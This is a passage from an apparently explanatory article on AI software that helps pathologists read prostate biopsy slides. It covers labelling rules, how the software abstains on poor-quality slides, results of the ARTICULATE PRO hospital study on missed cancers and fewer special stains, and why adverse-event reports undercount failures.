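Galen Second Read has a narrower stated target, prostatic adenocarcinoma. It can fail to flag a lymphoma and still work as labelled, but a pathologist might take the lack of an alert as a sign that the slide is benign. ArteraAI Prostate relies on the pathologist to exclude other diseases before anyone uploads the slide.

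A product that covers many cancer types might come with more evidence on rare ones. One such product, Paige's pan-cancer software, was still under FDA review in May 2026, according to Discoveries in Health Policy (2026), a blog that tracks these authorisations.

### A caution in the manual and a warning on the slide

US rules require the labelling of Paige Prostate and similar products to describe when the software may fail, such as when image quality is poor, and any limitations in the data used to develop it. The labelling must also include instructions for users to apply safeguards such as quality control. Innolitics' *ArteraAI Breast* describes nearly the same requirement for a newer product that predicts the course of breast cancer.

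This general caution and the permanent banner described earlier are the same for every slide. When Paige Prostate finds nothing suspicious, the viewer displays "Not Suspicious for Cancer - Area of Interest Not Available". This message would appear both for a sharp, complete slide of benign tissue and for a slide on which a fold had hidden the tumour from the software.

Galen Second Read checks individual slides by calculating how much tissue the image contains and how much of that tissue is out of focus. If either figure is outside its set range, the software abstains, meaning it produces no cancer score.

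Like the artefact thresholds discussed earlier, these ranges apply to the whole slide, so a slide could pass even if a small blurred area covered its only tumour. A slide with one of its three cores missing from the analysis might still contain enough tissue to pass. An unfamiliar disease would not show up in either figure.

The software also gives no further output for slides that it classifies as unlikely to contain cancer. A laboratory therefore has to make sure that its pathologists can tell these slides from ones that the software did not score. If the two look alike on the screen, a pathologist could wrongly assume that the software had found cancer unlikely in a slide it never scored.

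ArteraAI Prostate relies on staff for this step. Before uploading an image, they check that it is sharp, has no defects and includes all the tissue. This check can catch a core that the scanner skipped, but not tissue that the algorithm later ignores.

### Paige Prostate in three English hospitals

Routine use includes slides that a company's test may have left out. *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting* (Browning, Colling and colleagues, 2026) describes ARTICULATE PRO, a study of Paige Prostate at hospitals in Oxford, Coventry and Bristol. Pathologists used the software on 1,049 of the study's 1,613 cases (a case is all the biopsies from one procedure). Paige helped design the study but did not analyse the data, and two co-authors worked for the company.

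Pathologists in the study first worked without AI. Then, at two of the hospitals, they recorded a diagnosis for 386 cases before seeing the software's result. In the last phase, pathologists at all three hospitals could consult the software from the start, a use that goes beyond the second-reader role the FDA authorised.

The team excluded 47 further cases, mostly because of duplicate records and other administrative problems. In 14 of the 47, the software or its connection was unavailable, or slides were missing or had not been uploaded. Those 14 are 0.8% of all cases, or about 1.3% of those meant for AI if they all came from the AI phases. There may have been more failures, because the team did not systematically record scanning failures or software downtime. The study's rules also allowed staff to exclude slides if rescanning could not fix their poor image quality, but the listed reasons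 include no separate count of these.

The figures below, pooled across hospitals, compare the software's results with the final diagnoses. The "suspicious" cases had atypical small acinar proliferation, a few abnormal glands that do not allow a firm diagnosis of cancer.

| | Pathologist decided first | Software available from the start |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer or suspicious cases | 321 | 477 |
| Of these, not flagged by the software | 11 (3.4%) | 6 (1.3%) |
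| Definite cancers among those not flagged | 2 | 0 |
| Benign cases | 65 | 127 |
| Of these, flagged by the software | 22 (34%) | 13 (10%) |
| All cases without a flag | 54 | 120 |
| Of these, cancer or suspicious | 11 (20%) | 6 (5%) |

The software missed two of roughly 740 definite cancers, and the paper's main text describes neither. It also failed to flag 15 of about 55 suspicious cases. It had not learned to recognise suspicious cases as a separate category, and pathologists define that category inconsistently.

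These miss rates are probably too low, because the study scored whole cases rather than individual slides. An average case had eight or nine slides, and a flag on any of them counted as a success, even if the software had missed the cancer and marked a harmless gland on another slide. By contrast, FDA's review of Paige Prostate counted a mark in the wrong place as a miss. The final diagnoses also came from pathologists who had seen the software's results, so the rates leave out any cancer that both the pathologists and the software missed.

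In a survey at the end of the study, the pathologists ranked support for a benign diagnosis as the software's most useful function. All eight who replied agreed that it did not generally miss suspicious areas. Yet when the pathologists had decided first, one in five cases the software had not flagged turned out to be cancer or suspicious. Browning and colleagues point out this contrast and advise pathologists to keep examining all the tissue on every slide.

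### Disagreements and changed reports

The software and the pathologists often disagreed about grade. When the pathologists decided first, they and the software gave the same grade in 167 of 281 cancers (59%) and differed by more than one grade in 26 (9%). Under the study's rules, 142 of the 386 cases went for a special stain or a second opinion, and pathologists chose to send another 16. They changed the report in 21 cases (5.4%), and five of these changes could have affected treatment.

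The changes did not necessarily make the reports more accurate. The second pathologist could see both the first pathologist's opinion and the software's, and no independent panel set a reference diagnosis. Nineteen of the 21 changes were to the grade, on which specialists also disagree.

One of the other two changes led to a diagnosis of cancer. The pathologist had already noticed a tiny area, thought it was probably benign and considered ordering a stain, but waited because the software would check the slide next. When the software flagged the area, the pathologist ordered the stain. If the software had not flagged it, the pathologist might have reported the biopsy as benign.

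Pathologists also ordered fewer special stains once they could use the software from the start. At the three hospitals, the share of cases with a stain fell from 39% to 24%, 26% to 14% and 40% to 21%. This saves money and laboratory work, and may reflect well-founded confidence. But stains are one of the few ways to discover a cancer that both the pathologist and the software classify as benign. The study did not test whether any of the omitted stains would have changed a diagnosis.

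The University of Oxford announced the results in July 2026 in *Study shows AI can be safely deployed in NHS prostate cancer diagnosis*. The study supports a limited version of the title's claim. The software was usually available, specialist pathologists could work with it, and the proportions of benign and cancerous diagnoses did not change significantly. The study did not follow patients to see whether any were harmed, and its main results do not separate damaged slides from clean ones. Its diagnostic categories were benign, suspicious and adenocarcinoma, so it provides no miss rate for other cancers.

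### Local checks and reported failures

FDA's special rules for these products mostly cover what the manufacturer must test and disclose. The manufacturer must test the software on several scanners and at several sites, but the rules do not themselves require each laboratory to test it on its own slides. Browning and colleagues write that guidelines for validating AI in routine use are not yet available, and they offer their own gradual introduction of AI as a model.

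In that study, each pathologist first practised on about 20 selected cases. That is enough to learn how the software works but too few to measure how often it fails, since detecting all of 20 cancers would still be consistent with a miss rate of 14%. The phase in which pathologists recorded their own diagnosis first is a better local test, because it reveals disagreements before the software can influence anyone. However, it takes time, and one hospital abandoned it after 11 cases because of the extra data entry and mandatory second checks.

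Reports of harm after a product goes on sale are another source of evidence. In its clearance letter, FDA reminds Ibex that it must report adverse events related to its device. But a small number of reports would not show that the software rarely fails, because most failures would never lead to a report.

In this invented example, the software fails to flag 1,000 cancer slides in a year:

| What happens next | Slides remaining |
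|---|---|
| The software misses the cancer | 1,000 |
| The pathologist misses it too | 50 |
| No other core from the patient shows the cancer | 20 |
| A later biopsy reveals the cancer | 10 |
| The laboratory re-examines the old slide | 4 |
| Someone links the error to the software and reports it | 1 |

The last step is especially uncertain. The pathologist is responsible for the diagnosis, and software used as a second reader leaves no obvious trace when it raises no alert, so a laboratory may record the case simply as human error. To identify an artefact or an unfamiliar disease as the cause, someone would also need the original scan, the software's result and the software version. Even if every failure were reported, calculating a failure rate would require the number of slides processed.

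A laboratory could learn more by logging every slide that received no result, every rescan that changed the result, and every unflagged slide on which a pathologist found cancer. Noting the artefact or tumour type each time would show whether the failures cluster on the kinds of slide that the product's tests left out.
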